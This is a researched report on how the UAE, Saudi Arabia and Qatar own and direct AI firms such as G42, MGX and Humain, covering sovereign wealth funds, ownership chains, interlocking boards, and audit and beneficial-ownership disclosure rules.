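# Gulf AI Companies, State Power and the Governance Risks of State-Linked AI Firms

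## The Gulf monarchies, their wealth funds and their entry into AI

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are hereditary monarchies on the Persian Gulf whose public wealth depends on oil and gas. Since 2017 their governments and ruling families have built up AI companies at home, chiefly G42 and MGX in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh, and bought shares in AI companies abroad. By mid-2026 investors from the three states held stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had merged with the rocket company SpaceX earlier that year.

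A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) or the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run those models. A state-linked AI firm is an AI company or AI investor that a government or ruling family owns, chairs, finances or can direct, even if it is legally private. This last term does not imply wrongdoing, and it is defined broadly because a Gulf company's legal form is a poor guide to who directs it.

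### Who governs

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the highest authority in the country, according to the government's English text of the constitution (UAE Legislation, *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*). They meet in private, and a substantive decision needs five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The Federal National Council, which has forty members, is the nearest thing to a parliament. It can amend or reject a bill, but the president can issue the law anyway once the rulers ratify it. Freedom House, a US organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, reports in *United Arab Emirates* (2026) that the state allows limited elections to this council and bans political parties. It gave the country 18 points out of 100.

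Under Article 23 of the UAE constitution, natural resources belong to the emirate where they lie, not to the federation. Abu Dhabi has the most, so most of the big Emirati funds belong to Abu Dhabi and are under its ruler, Mohammed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also president of the UAE.

Saudi Arabia is a unitary monarchy. Its Basic Law, available in English as the Constitute Project's *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2013)*, restricts the throne to the sons and grandsons of the founder, King Abdulaziz, and makes the king the ultimate source of judicial, executive and regulatory power. The state owns all natural resources and the revenue from them. The king appoints the consultative Shura Council, may dissolve it, and issues laws and budgets by decree. In practice most observers regard the king's son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, as the ruler. No national officials are elected, and Freedom House's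 *Saudi Arabia* scores the country 9 out of 100 for freedom.

Qatar briefly came closest to an elected legislature. Its constitution enshrines the rule of the Al Thani family, according to the BTI, a German index of political and economic transformation. In 2021 Qataris elected two-thirds of the Shura Council for the first time. International IDEA's *Constitutional referendum ends Shura Council elections* (2024) reports that 90.6 per cent of voters approved ending these elections in November 2024, on a turnout of 84 per cent. The emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, had argued that candidates were competing within families and tribes, and had raised the effect on social cohesion, as ABC News reported in *Qatar's ruler says his nation will vote on abandoning legislative elections*.

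Accounts of the council's power differ. *The Shura Council*, published by Qatar's Government Communications Office, credits it with control over the executive, since it approves the budget and its members can question ministers. The US broadcaster VOA reported that it has no say over defence, economic or investment policy. Both accounts can be true, but VOA's matters more for a sovereign wealth fund because it covers investment policy.

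### From oil income to investment funds

When a Gulf state earns more from oil and gas than it spends, a sovereign wealth fund invests the difference. According to *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll 2026), a study for the German research institute SWP, the Gulf states put most of their surplus into safe assets until the 1990s, mainly US government bonds. Then oil prices rose sharply between 2002 and 2008, and the funds moved into companies, infrastructure and private equity. Saudi Arabia followed later, and its fund, PIF, was an obscure state vehicle until 2015. Governments can also give a fund assets other than surplus revenue. PIF wrote down several oversized building projects in 2024, but its assets still grew by 19 per cent because it received more shares in Aramco, the state oil company.

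Roll counts about $3.5 trillion in five funds: PIF, QIA, and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, ADQ and Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA). That is nearly a quarter of the world's sovereign wealth fund assets. In January 2026, after Roll's count, Abu Dhabi folded ADQ into L'imad, a new fund under the emirate's crown prince, as Semafor reported in *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026).

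The rulers of Abu Dhabi and Qatar appoint the members of their funds' governing bodies, and the Saudi king appoints PIF's board by royal decree. No parliament oversees these funds. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, is also state-owned but is under close democratic oversight. Roll concludes that the Gulf funds' independence in choosing investments is largely nominal.

The Gulf governments deny that they use their funds for political ends. In 2008 Abu Dhabi published an open letter to American and European officials, stating that it had never used its funds as instruments of foreign policy and never would. ADIA, Mubadala, QIA and PIF have all signed up to the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code on the governance and transparency of such funds. Some scholars also think the worry is exaggerated, since a ruler who sacrifices returns for diplomacy has less money for welfare at home. Roll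 concedes that it is hard to find direct proof of a political motive behind a particular investment.

Who controls the funds is well documented, but the motive for any one deal usually is not. At least one state has clearly drawn on its fund in an emergency. When Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others blockaded Qatar in 2017, QIA moved at least $20 billion to the finance ministry at short notice. The transfer was defensive, and most governments that had the money would have done the same.

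### Why AI developers need investors of this size

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors including MGX, and said it would use the money to expand its computing capacity, according to Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*. That is more than half of the $119 billion that the seven largest Gulf funds together spent in 2025, a record year for Gulf investment. PIF spent $36.2 billion of that across all industries, more than any other state-owned investor, according to Global SWF (2026), a firm that tracks state investors and is the source of both 2025 figures. The Gulf funds matter because few investors can contribute noticeably to a round of this size, but the size also means that they invest alongside many others.

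It is harder to tell how much of their money has gone into AI so far. The figure in Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* is worldwide, covers 2025 and includes digitalisation in general. Global SWF puts the AI total at $21 billion over six years. The gap is presumably due to differences in what counts as AI, and any single number warrants caution.

Electricity is the other bottleneck. The campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American partners is planned to supply up to 5 gigawatts of power. The United States has added an average of only about 1 gigawatt of generating capacity a year since 2010, net of closures, based on figures in Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. One American transmission line took more than 15 years to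 go from proposal to groundbreaking. A Gulf government can decide to give a project land, money and electricity, even where the market would not.

That ability has limits. One of the RAND paper's examples is Neom, the new city that Saudi Arabia is building in the desert. The state kept funding it after private investors held back, but planners still had to shrink parts of it. Kalra and colleagues also say they did not choose their cases to be representative.

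American firms design most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025). The Gulf states therefore need Washington's permission to buy chips, the one component they cannot supply themselves despite their money and power.

### The entry into AI, 2017 to 2026

The UAE was the first Gulf monarchy to move into AI. In October 2017 it launched a national AI strategy that aimed to make it a world leader by 2031, and it was the first country to appoint a minister of state for AI. Meanwhile, PIF and Mubadala were investing heavily in the Vision Fund, a $93 billion technology fund run by Japan's SoftBank. Financial analysts criticised such investments at the time, and Hancock thinks some of the criticism was fair. WeWork, one of the fund's best-known holdings, went bankrupt.

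National institutions came next. G42, an AI and cloud-computing company, started in Abu Dhabi in 2018, and Saudi Arabia set up its Data and AI Authority in 2019. Gulf funds invested in China as well as the United States. According to Roll, a PIF subsidiary put more than $200 million into SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, in 2022, and QIA invested in the American data company Databricks in 2023. Abu Dhabi created MGX in 2024 to invest in AI and other advanced technology. Humain, a PIF-backed company whose remit includes Arabic AI models, followed in 2025.

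The large American holdings are recent. QIA invested in xAI in December 2024. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, and its stake became SpaceX shares soon afterwards. MGX took part in the same round. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi asset manager, has invested in OpenAI. After the US-Israeli war on Iran began, the five biggest Gulf funds kept investing, spending almost $26 billion from March to May 2026, most of it in developed markets (Fortune, 2026).

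### The governments' reasons

All three governments give diversification as their reason, and it is the one they have given longest. Oil and gas income swings with prices and will not last forever, and each state has a long-term plan, a "vision" for 2030, to reduce its dependence on that income. As part of this effort, Saudi Arabia now wants AI to contribute 12 per cent of GDP by the end of the decade and the UAE wants 40 per cent by 2031, according to Hancock. The UAE's target is so high that it must depend heavily on what counts as AI's contribution.

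Security here means both control over a technology that the state expects to rely on and military defence. Singh and Sengupta describe a wider wish among governments for "sovereign AI", meaning national control over data, compute and models, and class the UAE and Saudi Arabia as state-led cases. On the military side, the Congressional Research Service's *Qatar* (2025) explains that the country has fewer than 300,000 citizens and depends heavily on outside help for its defence. Qatar also hosts the forward headquarters of the US military command for the Middle East.

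In Roll's reading, the Gulf monarchies' earlier purchases of US government bonds helped to cement their alliance with the United States as well as to store wealth. AI investment seems to continue this approach, although the stated aims of the AI partnership that the UAE and the United States announced in 2025 are more modest and concern infrastructure and secure supply chains. The United States also has an interest in Gulf investment. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has called Gulf capital an "external accelerator" for America's own AI build-out.

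### Owner, customer, regulator, host and investor

Suppose a hospital network's AI system starts to leak patient records. In most countries, several parties could respond. The AI company's owners could replace its managers, the hospitals could cancel the contract, a data regulator could impose a fine, and whoever hosts the servers could cut off service. An outside investor could demand an explanation or sell its shares. Any one of them might fail to act, but because their interests differ, there is a fair chance that somebody will.

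A Gulf state can regulate AI companies, own them, buy from them, host them and invest in them. If it owns the company, a regulator who imposes a fine costs their own government money and may embarrass a member of the ruling family. If it is also the customer, the ministry that would cancel the contract reports to the same ruler as the supplier's chairman. As host, it controls the land, power supply and law around a data centre, which a foreign tenant has to consider before complaining. As an investor in a foreign developer, it may contribute to the next funding round, which could make the developer slower to refuse the state's requests as a customer. These possibilities follow from the structure and are not findings about what any of the three states has done.

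Emirati law partly addresses the problem. Article 62 of the constitution bars the prime minister, his deputies and ministers from commercial or financial activity while in office, but it does not mention the rulers or posts such as national security adviser. The national security adviser, Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs both ADIA and MGX.

A state with several roles can also choose which one to present. When PIF bought the English football club Newcastle United, it gave assurances that the Saudi state would not control the club. In an American lawsuit over LIV Golf, a golf series that PIF finances, the fund's governor argued that PIF was an instrument of the Saudi state and therefore immune from a subpoena. Roll presents the two positions together, and they are hard to reconcile.

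Several factors could limit the risks of state ownership. A government that owns a company can order it to fix a fault immediately, without waiting for a court. A fund with hundreds of billions invested abroad has good reason to protect its reputation there. The three states are rivals as often as partners, so they do not invest as one bloc. Foreign partners and the US government can impose their own conditions, and the Gulf states are not alone in regulating companies that they buy from or partly own. Assessing a particular company therefore requires establishing which checks remain when one state fills several of these roles, and whether anyone outside that state's reach can supply the missing ones.

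## Who owns and directs the Gulf's AI companies

Which checks remain on a state-linked AI firm depends on who owns it and who gives it orders, and these can be different people. Cash-flow rights are the share of a company's profits and value that an owner is entitled to. Control rights are the power to appoint directors, vote, veto or give orders. The distinction hardly matters in a firm with a single owner, but most Gulf AI companies belong to ownership chains, in which one company owns part of another, which owns part of a third.

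Suppose a family owns 51 per cent of company A, A owns 51 per cent of B, and B owns 51 per cent of C. The family's share of C's profits is the product of the stakes, 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 per cent. But the family still directs C, because it picks A's board, which picks B's board, which picks C's. If an owner holds stakes in the same company through several chains, its total share of the profits is the sum of the products for each chain.

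The majority test for control is only a rule of thumb. A shareholders' agreement can give a small shareholder a veto, and a large shareholder can often control a company with less than half the votes when the rest are spread among many small shareholders.

### Humain

Saudi Arabia's Humain has the easiest ownership to trace of these companies because it has only two shareholders. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 as a PIF company. That October, PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet for Aramco to buy a stake, and on 1 November 2026 they announced that the deal had closed, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). PIF keeps 51 per cent. Aramco holds 49 per cent through a wholly owned subsidiary, and is paying in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing AI, computing and digital assets. PIF had already transferred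 its own Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence to Humain. Because of these asset contributions, Humain's value cannot be worked out from the cash figure alone.

Aramco has some private shareholders, who therefore indirectly own a small part of Humain. After a share sale in mid-2024, the Saudi government held about 81.5 per cent of Aramco directly, PIF and its subsidiaries held 16 per cent, and other shareholders held about 2.5 per cent. If those stakes have not changed, the cash-flow rights in Humain are as follows.

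| Holder | Through PIF's 51% | Through Aramco's 49% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | 51.0% | 16% × 49% = 7.8% | 58.8% |
| Saudi government, directly | none | 81.5% × 49% = 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Other Aramco shareholders | none | 2.5% × 49% = 1.2% | 1.2% |

PIF belongs to the state, so the state as a whole is entitled to nearly 99 per cent of Humain's profits. The exact figures make little difference to this result. Even if the government sold another tenth of Aramco to the public, outsiders' share of Humain would be only about 6 per cent.

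Control is even less divided. PIF has the majority, and if it sold two percentage points of its stake to Aramco, the majority would pass to Aramco, which the state also controls. The crown prince chairs PIF, according to the two shareholders' Arabic announcement of the 2025 terms, which Zawya published. The launch announcement named him chairman of Humain too. When PIF and Aramco signed the 2025 terms, Yasir Al-Rumayyan was both PIF's governor and Aramco's chairman.

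The two shareholders could still disagree over pricing. Aramco expects to use Humain's computing in its own operations, so it would like low prices, while PIF would presumably prefer higher profits. If Aramco obtained a veto, it could use it in such a dispute, but the shareholders do not appear to have published their agreement. Nobody outside the Saudi state has enough votes to affect the outcome.

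### G42

The size of each stake in G42 is not public, although the companies below it are fairly well documented.

G42 has three known shareholders besides any holding of the ruling family. Mubadala took a stake in 2020 and transferred two technology businesses to G42, Injazat and the data-centre operator Khazna, but did not disclose the size of the stake, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, invested $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Both are minority shareholders, but their percentage stakes cannot be calculated without the valuations at which they bought.

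Mubadala's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2022) describes the fund as wholly owned by the Government of Abu Dhabi, so the state owns part of G42 through Mubadala's stake. Published accounts have also called Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, G42's chairman, its controlling shareholder, but without a figure for his holding, outsiders cannot check this or tell how much of the company he owns personally.

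European merger notices do not settle who ultimately controls G42. When Khazna and the Italian energy company Eni proposed a joint data-centre venture in July 2026, the notice named Group 42 Holding as Khazna's ultimate controller, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission was notified of Khazna and Eni's proposed data centre joint venture* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU clears Ireland power link and auto lighting deals*, which covers a different case, names the Abu Dhabi government as Mubadala's ultimate controller. The difference is consistent with G42's position that it is a private company, but it could equally mean that the short public description of the Khazna case traced control no further than the holding company.

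Presight, a data-analytics subsidiary of G42, shows how far control of a company can be separated from its profits. It trades on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange and discloses its shareholders. According to Presight, at the end of 2025 G42 held 68.4 per cent of the company, International Tech Group 15 per cent and an affiliate of the state oil company ADNOC 4 per cent, while the remaining 12.6 per cent was in free float. Aletihad reported that International Tech Group is a subsidiary of International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate. Tahnoon chairs both IHC and G42, so companies he chairs hold 83.4 per cent of Presight, directly or through a subsidiary.

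Presight in turn owns 51 per cent of AIQ, which makes AI for the energy industry, and ADNOC owns the other 49 per cent. G42's share of AIQ's profits is 68.4 per cent of 51 per cent, or just under 35 per cent. ADNOC's is 49 per cent plus its 4 per cent of Presight's 51 per cent, or about 51 per cent in total if it owns the affiliate outright. ADNOC is therefore entitled to more of the profits than G42 but has the smaller vote. It also has influence that its voting share doesn't measure, because it is AIQ's major customer and its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, chairs Presight. The same caution about voting shares applies at the top of G42.

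### MGX

MGX launched in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as its founding partners. Abu Dhabi's government was to provide new capital for MGX's first deals, people familiar with the matter said in a report carried by The Edge Malaysia. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, is MGX's vice-chairman, and its chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, also came from Mubadala.

Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited* gives a more precise account of the ownership, but it is a poor source, a page on an anonymous and openly partisan website. It summarises a form that MGX filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2025. The summary traces between 50 and 75 per cent of the holding company above MGX to the Abu Dhabi government through Mubadala, and a stake in the same range to G42. If both figures are right, each stake must be exactly half.

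If the summary is accurate, the state holds half of the management company through Mubadala, plus an indirect share through Mubadala's stake in G42, which holds the other half. If Mubadala owned a hypothetical 20 per cent of G42, the state's total share would be 60 per cent. Neither founding partner could outvote the other, which would normally make deadlock likely, but Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, and his brother rules the emirate that owns Mubadala. Confirming any of this would require the filing itself.

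Owning the management company is also different from owning the money it invests. In July 2026 MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for its first fund from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026). The fund is a limited partnership, and ADGM's *MGX Fund ILP*, an entry in the public register of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, lists MGX Fund Management Limited as its manager. Investors in a limited partnership normally supply most of the money and take most of the profit, while the manager decides what to buy and sell and how to vote the shares.

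An American pension fund could therefore own part of MGX's stake in an AI developer without any say in how MGX uses it. The share of the $49 billion that came from Abu Dhabi's own institutions does not appear to be public. That figure would show who would bear the losses if AI valuations fell, but MGX would make the decisions regardless of who supplied the money.

### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices

Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, born in 1968, is a son of the UAE's founding president and a younger brother of the current one, Mohammed bin Zayed. He became national security adviser in 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in 2023. According to Outlook India's 2026 profile *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, his security role extends to food, energy and "technological sovereignty". He also chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which makes and carries out the emirate's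 policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment.

Besides G42, MGX and IHC, he chairs ADIA, whose assets the profile puts at more than $1 trillion, and First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest lender. He also chairs Royal Group, a conglomerate of more than 60 companies. Outlook India also lists him as chairman of ADQ, but this is probably out of date, since the crown prince's fund L'imad has absorbed ADQ.

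Tahnoon's roles overlap in ordinary business. Suppose Abu Dhabi's AI council decides that hospitals should keep patient data on computers inside the emirate. G42 sells that kind of service, MGX owns part of a data-centre company that could house the machines, and the national security adviser has a legitimate interest in where the data goes. Tahnoon would be involved in the policy, the sale, the investment and the security review. He might handle every stage properly, but no stage would require the agreement of someone independent of him.

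Tahnoon answers to his brother, the ruler. He holds his main state offices by decree, and the ruler can dismiss him the same way. The transfer of ADQ shows that the ruler can also move a very large fund from one relative to another without a shareholder vote. Tahnoon's freedom therefore depends on his brother's confidence, but customers, patients and foreign regulators cannot use this constraint.

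The arrangement has an advantage for foreign governments, which can get a security promise from the man who can enforce it across the company, the investor and the state. When American officials objected to G42's Chinese ties, the company announced within months that it had sold its investments in China. A firm with scattered shareholders might have taken longer to agree.

### Two boards with the same majority

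Companies have interlocking boards when they share directors. The Abu Dhabi Media Office named the participants in G42's 2025 year-end board meeting, and WAM (2026), the UAE's state news agency, named those who attended MGX's meeting on 19 October 2026. Neither notice is presented as a full list of directors, but together they show the following.

| Name | Main post elsewhere or in management | G42 | MGX |
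|---|---|---|---|
| Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan | National security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | Chair | Chair |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala | Director | Vice-chair |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance | Director | Director |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42 | Director | Director |
| Martin Edelman | American lawyer, general counsel of G42 | Director | Director |
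| Brad Smith | President of Microsoft | Director | No |
| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake | Director | No |
| Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi | Chief executive of MGX | No | Managing director |

Five people sit on the boards of both G42, which has seven directors, and MGX, which has six. If each director has one vote, these five can pass any ordinary board decision at either company without the other directors' votes.

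Some of this overlap is unremarkable, because Mubadala and G42 founded MGX together and founders usually want board seats. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX talks AI investment strategy, deal access* attributes MGX's access to deals that other investors cannot get into partly to its "powerful principals", Tahnoon and Al Mubarak. Shared directors also save time, because directors who have approved a plan at G42 need little explanation of it at MGX.

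Sharing directors creates a conflict when the two companies' interests differ. Directors normally owe loyalty to each company they serve, but someone who serves both the buyer and the seller cannot seek the best price for each. The usual remedy is for conflicted directors to withdraw and let the others decide. Based on these lists, if the five shared directors withdrew from an MGX decision, only MGX's own chief executive would remain.

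G42 is the majority shareholder in Khazna. MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* reports that the telecoms company e& agreed in 2025 to sell its 40 per cent stake for $2.2 billion under a deal struck with G42, and that MGX and Silver Lake became minority shareholders. Silver Lake already owned part of G42. The seller, e&, was an outside party, which gives some assurance that the price was fair, although the federal government is e&'s majority owner.

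G42's cloud business, Core42, needs data-centre space and benefits from low rent at Khazna, while MGX, a minority investor in Khazna, benefits from high rent. MGX's fund investors share in the result, since Khazna is in the portfolio that Khaleej Times lists. If a rent dispute came to G42's board and everyone with an interest in Khazna's other shareholders recused themselves, Durban would have to leave with the five, and only Brad Smith would remain. Microsoft also buys computing capacity in the UAE, so Smith might have to consider recusing himself too.

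No evidence has emerged that anyone mispriced the Khazna deal or a lease. The companies may use outside valuers, special committees or written rules on conflicts of interest, any of which would help. But these protections would have to replace the checks that separate boards provide elsewhere, and outsiders cannot see whether the protections exist.

Al Zaabi heads the department responsible for the emirate's finances and sits on the board of MGX, which was to start with the emirate's money. If MGX asks for more, he should check whether it spent the last instalment well, but he will have helped decide how to spend it.

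### The Technology Innovation Institute and Qatar's bodies

The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the openly released Falcon language models, is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body set up in 2020. The institute has no shareholders or ordinary cash-flow rights, and the government controls it through appointments and budgets.

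Faisal Al Bannai has been the council's secretary general since it began. He is also an adviser to the president with the rank of minister, and chairs EDGE, the Emirati defence group he helped create. He is a member of the AI council that Tahnoon chairs, which links the two men's organisations at the policy level, although G42 does not own the institute. AI71, a commercial company, sells products built on the Falcon models. Al Bannai launched it in 2023 with Khaled bin Mohamed, now Abu Dhabi's crown prince, and it operates through the research council's commercial arm.

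Abu Dhabi has at least two senior centers of authority over AI, one around Tahnoon and one around the research council. They may compete for money and staff, and having two developers in the emirate gives a ministry some choice of supplier. However, both answer to the same ruler, who can end the competition if he no longer finds it useful.

The Qatari state founded the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) in 2005 and owns all of it. As of 2025 the fund's chairman was Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saoud Al Thani, a member of the ruling family who is also governor of the central bank. In December 2025 QIA created an AI subsidiary, Qai, which announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure with Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. The partners do not appear to have published how the venture is split between them. Qatar's AI holdings are simpler to trace than Abu Dhabi's, mainly because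 there are fewer of them, but Qai is too new for anyone to predict much about its behavior from its ownership.

### How much the outside shareholders can change

G42 and MGX present themselves as private firms. Khaleej Times calls MGX a "private investment firm" in the same sentence that gives the security post held by MGX's chairman. The two descriptions are compatible because "private" can mean that a company's shares do not trade on an exchange, which is true of G42 and MGX. It can also mean that the state does not own or direct the company. The evidence for this second claim is outside investment by Microsoft and Silver Lake in G42, and by investors from four regions in MGX's fund.

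That capital does bring some control rights. Silver Lake announced in 2021 that Durban would join G42's board in connection with its investment, and Smith's seat came with Microsoft's investment. A director can ask for documents, put objections in the minutes and warn the other directors that a plan would break American law. Both are also executives from well-known American companies who would find it awkward to approve something that later caused a scandal at home. Their colleagues know this, so management may drop a bad idea before it reaches them.

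The directors from Silver Lake and Microsoft cannot win a vote on their own. Silver Lake's 2021 announcement named Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao as G42's other directors. All four were still on the board at the end of 2025, by which time Edelman and Microsoft's Smith had also joined. An investor may have negotiated a veto over particular matters, such as selling a subsidiary or changing the company's business, but such vetoes typically protect the investor's money. A veto over which government agency G42 may serve would be unusual.

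Microsoft probably has more influence over G42 as a supplier than as a shareholder. G42 runs much of its business on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft could slow or withhold services without asking G42's board. Microsoft also depends on the relationship, since it has committed large sums to the UAE and would lose business in a dispute. Silver Lake's position is simpler, because it needs its stake in G42 to be worth more when it sells.

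This gives both investors a reason to help G42 overcome objections from others. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) counts the investors' influence in Washington as part of the UAE's leverage, because they have a stake in G42's continued access to advanced chips. On chips, these outside shareholders are closer to allies of the company than to monitors of it.

The strongest outside pressure on G42's ownership comes from the US government, which owns no stake in the company. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let American exporters ship top-end AI chips to G42 and Core42 without individual licences. That status expires in April 2027 unless the two become US companies or the department renews its approval. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 replied that it already has "substantial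 ties to the United States" through its partners and American shareholders, and would comply with all applicable requirements.

Whether control of G42 would change depends on what "US company" means. If G42 only had to incorporate in an American state, American company law would apply to the new entity, but the same shareholders could still choose the same directors. Selling a majority stake to an American buyer would end the present owners' control. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale. EnterpriseAM raises a compromise in which the most sensitive parts of the business would come under American control with a separate board. The present owners could then keep most of the profits from those parts but would give up the power to direct them.

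The US government could also take a stake, or a "golden share" as it did when Nippon Steel bought US Steel. A golden share carries vetoes but little or no claim on profits, so the government would hold control rights with few cash-flow rights, the reverse of what an investor in MGX's fund holds.

G42 would lose part of its business if real control passed to American owners. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments on the understanding that their data stays under their own legal and political control, but American law enforcement with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch. Abu Dhabi would also have to sell a company it regards as a national champion. Because the ownership stakes at the top of G42 are not public, outsiders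 could not tell how much of the sale price would go to the state and how much to members of the ruling family.

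## Disclosure, audit and legal accountability at home

The missing figures on G42's shareholders are part of a wider lack of public information. Outsiders normally learn what a large company does from its accounts, ownership records, auditors, lawsuits, parliamentary questions, reporters and unhappy employees. Most of these sources exist in some form in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, but the office that receives a company's records usually belongs to the state that also owns or directs the company, and the public sees much less.

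### Accounts and auditors

Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) is a financial free zone with its own company law, registrar, financial regulator and courts. Its regulator licenses MGX, and its company law applies to any G42 company registered there. Humain is subject to Saudi law.

A private company in the zone must file yearly accounts within nine months of the end of its financial year, and a public company within six, according to ADGM. Since July 2026, companies have also had to report their revenue and staff numbers, whether an auditor checked the accounts, and the auditor's name, type of opinion and fee, according to ADGM's *Annual Accounts Filing* (2026). These details are useful because, for instance, a very low audit fee for a large group can mean that the auditor did little work. But the registrar accepts accounts as submitted, without confirming that they comply with the law, and the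 guidance does not mention public access to them. ADGM also exempts small companies and some subsidiaries from the audit.

The registrar punishes companies that fail to file. Aletihad (2026) reported that it fined Half Moon Investments and its three directors a total of $37,500 over the company's 2023 accounts. A personal fine of $10,000 is probably large enough to concern most directors, but it would hardly matter to the manager of a $49 billion fund.

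Some companies can legally keep more off the public register by using ADGM's "restricted scope company" form. ADGM introduced it as a "deregulated vehicle" that might suit some corporate groups and regional investors. According to *ADGM Restricted Scope Company (RSC)*, a guide by the law firm NeoLegal, the registrar still receives full information, but the public register restricts details of shareholders and annual filings. Only a vehicle for one family's wealth or a subsidiary in a group qualifies. Companies around G42 and MGX could fit either description, but this does not establish that any of them uses the form. The form also does not always mean secrecy, since investors in bonds issued by Mubadala's MDGH GMTN (RSC) Ltd still get a prospectus and audited accounts.

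An audit is also limited to telling shareholders whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances. At G42, those shareholders include the people who direct the company, as well as Microsoft and Silver Lake. An auditor could give a clean opinion on a company that sold a ministry an unreliable AI system, as long as the company recorded the sale correctly.

Some of Humain's financial figures could become public through its shareholders' accounts. Aramco is listed on the Saudi exchange and reports under international accounting standards, which require summary figures for each material joint venture or associate but let the company combine the rest. Aramco has earned roughly $100 billion a year recently and is paying about $2.6 billion into Humain, so Humain may be too small for a separate entry. PIF also publishes consolidated accounts, but a young subsidiary's costs are hard to find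 in the totals of a fund with more than $900 billion.

### Listed subsidiaries

G42's listed companies are its best-documented parts. Bayanat, a mapping and data company, was the first technology company on the Abu Dhabi exchange, and Presight followed as G42's second listing, according to Trends MENA's *G42 is leading listings of tech companies on ADX*. A listed company has to publish regular results, announce important events and identify its large shareholders, so outsiders can calculate who gets Presight's profits but not who gets G42's.

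Those duties apply to the listed company and its subsidiaries. They do not require G42 to publish its own accounts or disclose what it charges other customers. A Presight shareholder can ask about a contract between Presight and G42, but has no right to information about a contract between G42 and a security agency.

Accounting rules leave another gap. Companies normally have to disclose dealings with related parties, such as a parent company. International Accounting Standard 24 relaxes this requirement for companies controlled by the same government, which have to describe only their significant dealings with each other. The exemption is reasonable in a country where the state owns the power company, the airline and several banks, since a full list would be very long. But it also means that companies can disclose less detail when one part of the state sells AI to another.

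### Who counts as the owner

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the shares are in someone else's name. Under ADGM's *Beneficial Ownership*, a company must look for anyone who holds 25 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, and for anyone with ultimate control, such as the right to appoint or remove most of the board. If it finds nobody, it must record its senior managers. The control test applies even when the company has already identified a large shareholder, so it must also record a chairman who has a small stake but the right to choose the board.

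The owner must normally be a human being, but the rules also accept a listed company, a company wholly owned by the federal government or an emirate's government, or one created by an emir's decree. If Mubadala and G42 each owned half of an MGX company, the record for Mubadala's half could stop at Mubadala, without naming any person who directs it, because the Abu Dhabi government wholly owns Mubadala. For G42's half, the MGX company would have to trace ownership up the chain until it reached a human being or another exempt body.

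The record also contains less about an owner that is a state company. ADGM's *Beneficial Ownership and Control Regulations 2022* (2022) require a person's record to state why he or she counts as an owner, while a state company's record needs only its name, contact and registration details and a start date. This doesn't help identify which official gives the orders. The lighter requirement makes sense for a register meant to catch money launderers, because a government has little need to hide its money from its own registrar.

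The public cannot read the ownership record. A bank or other regulated business may ask for a certificate naming a company's owners, but it needs that company's written consent and a reason connected with money laundering or terrorist property. The penalty for false information can reach $54 million, so the confidential record may well be accurate, and the registrar could know who controls a company when the company's customers do not.

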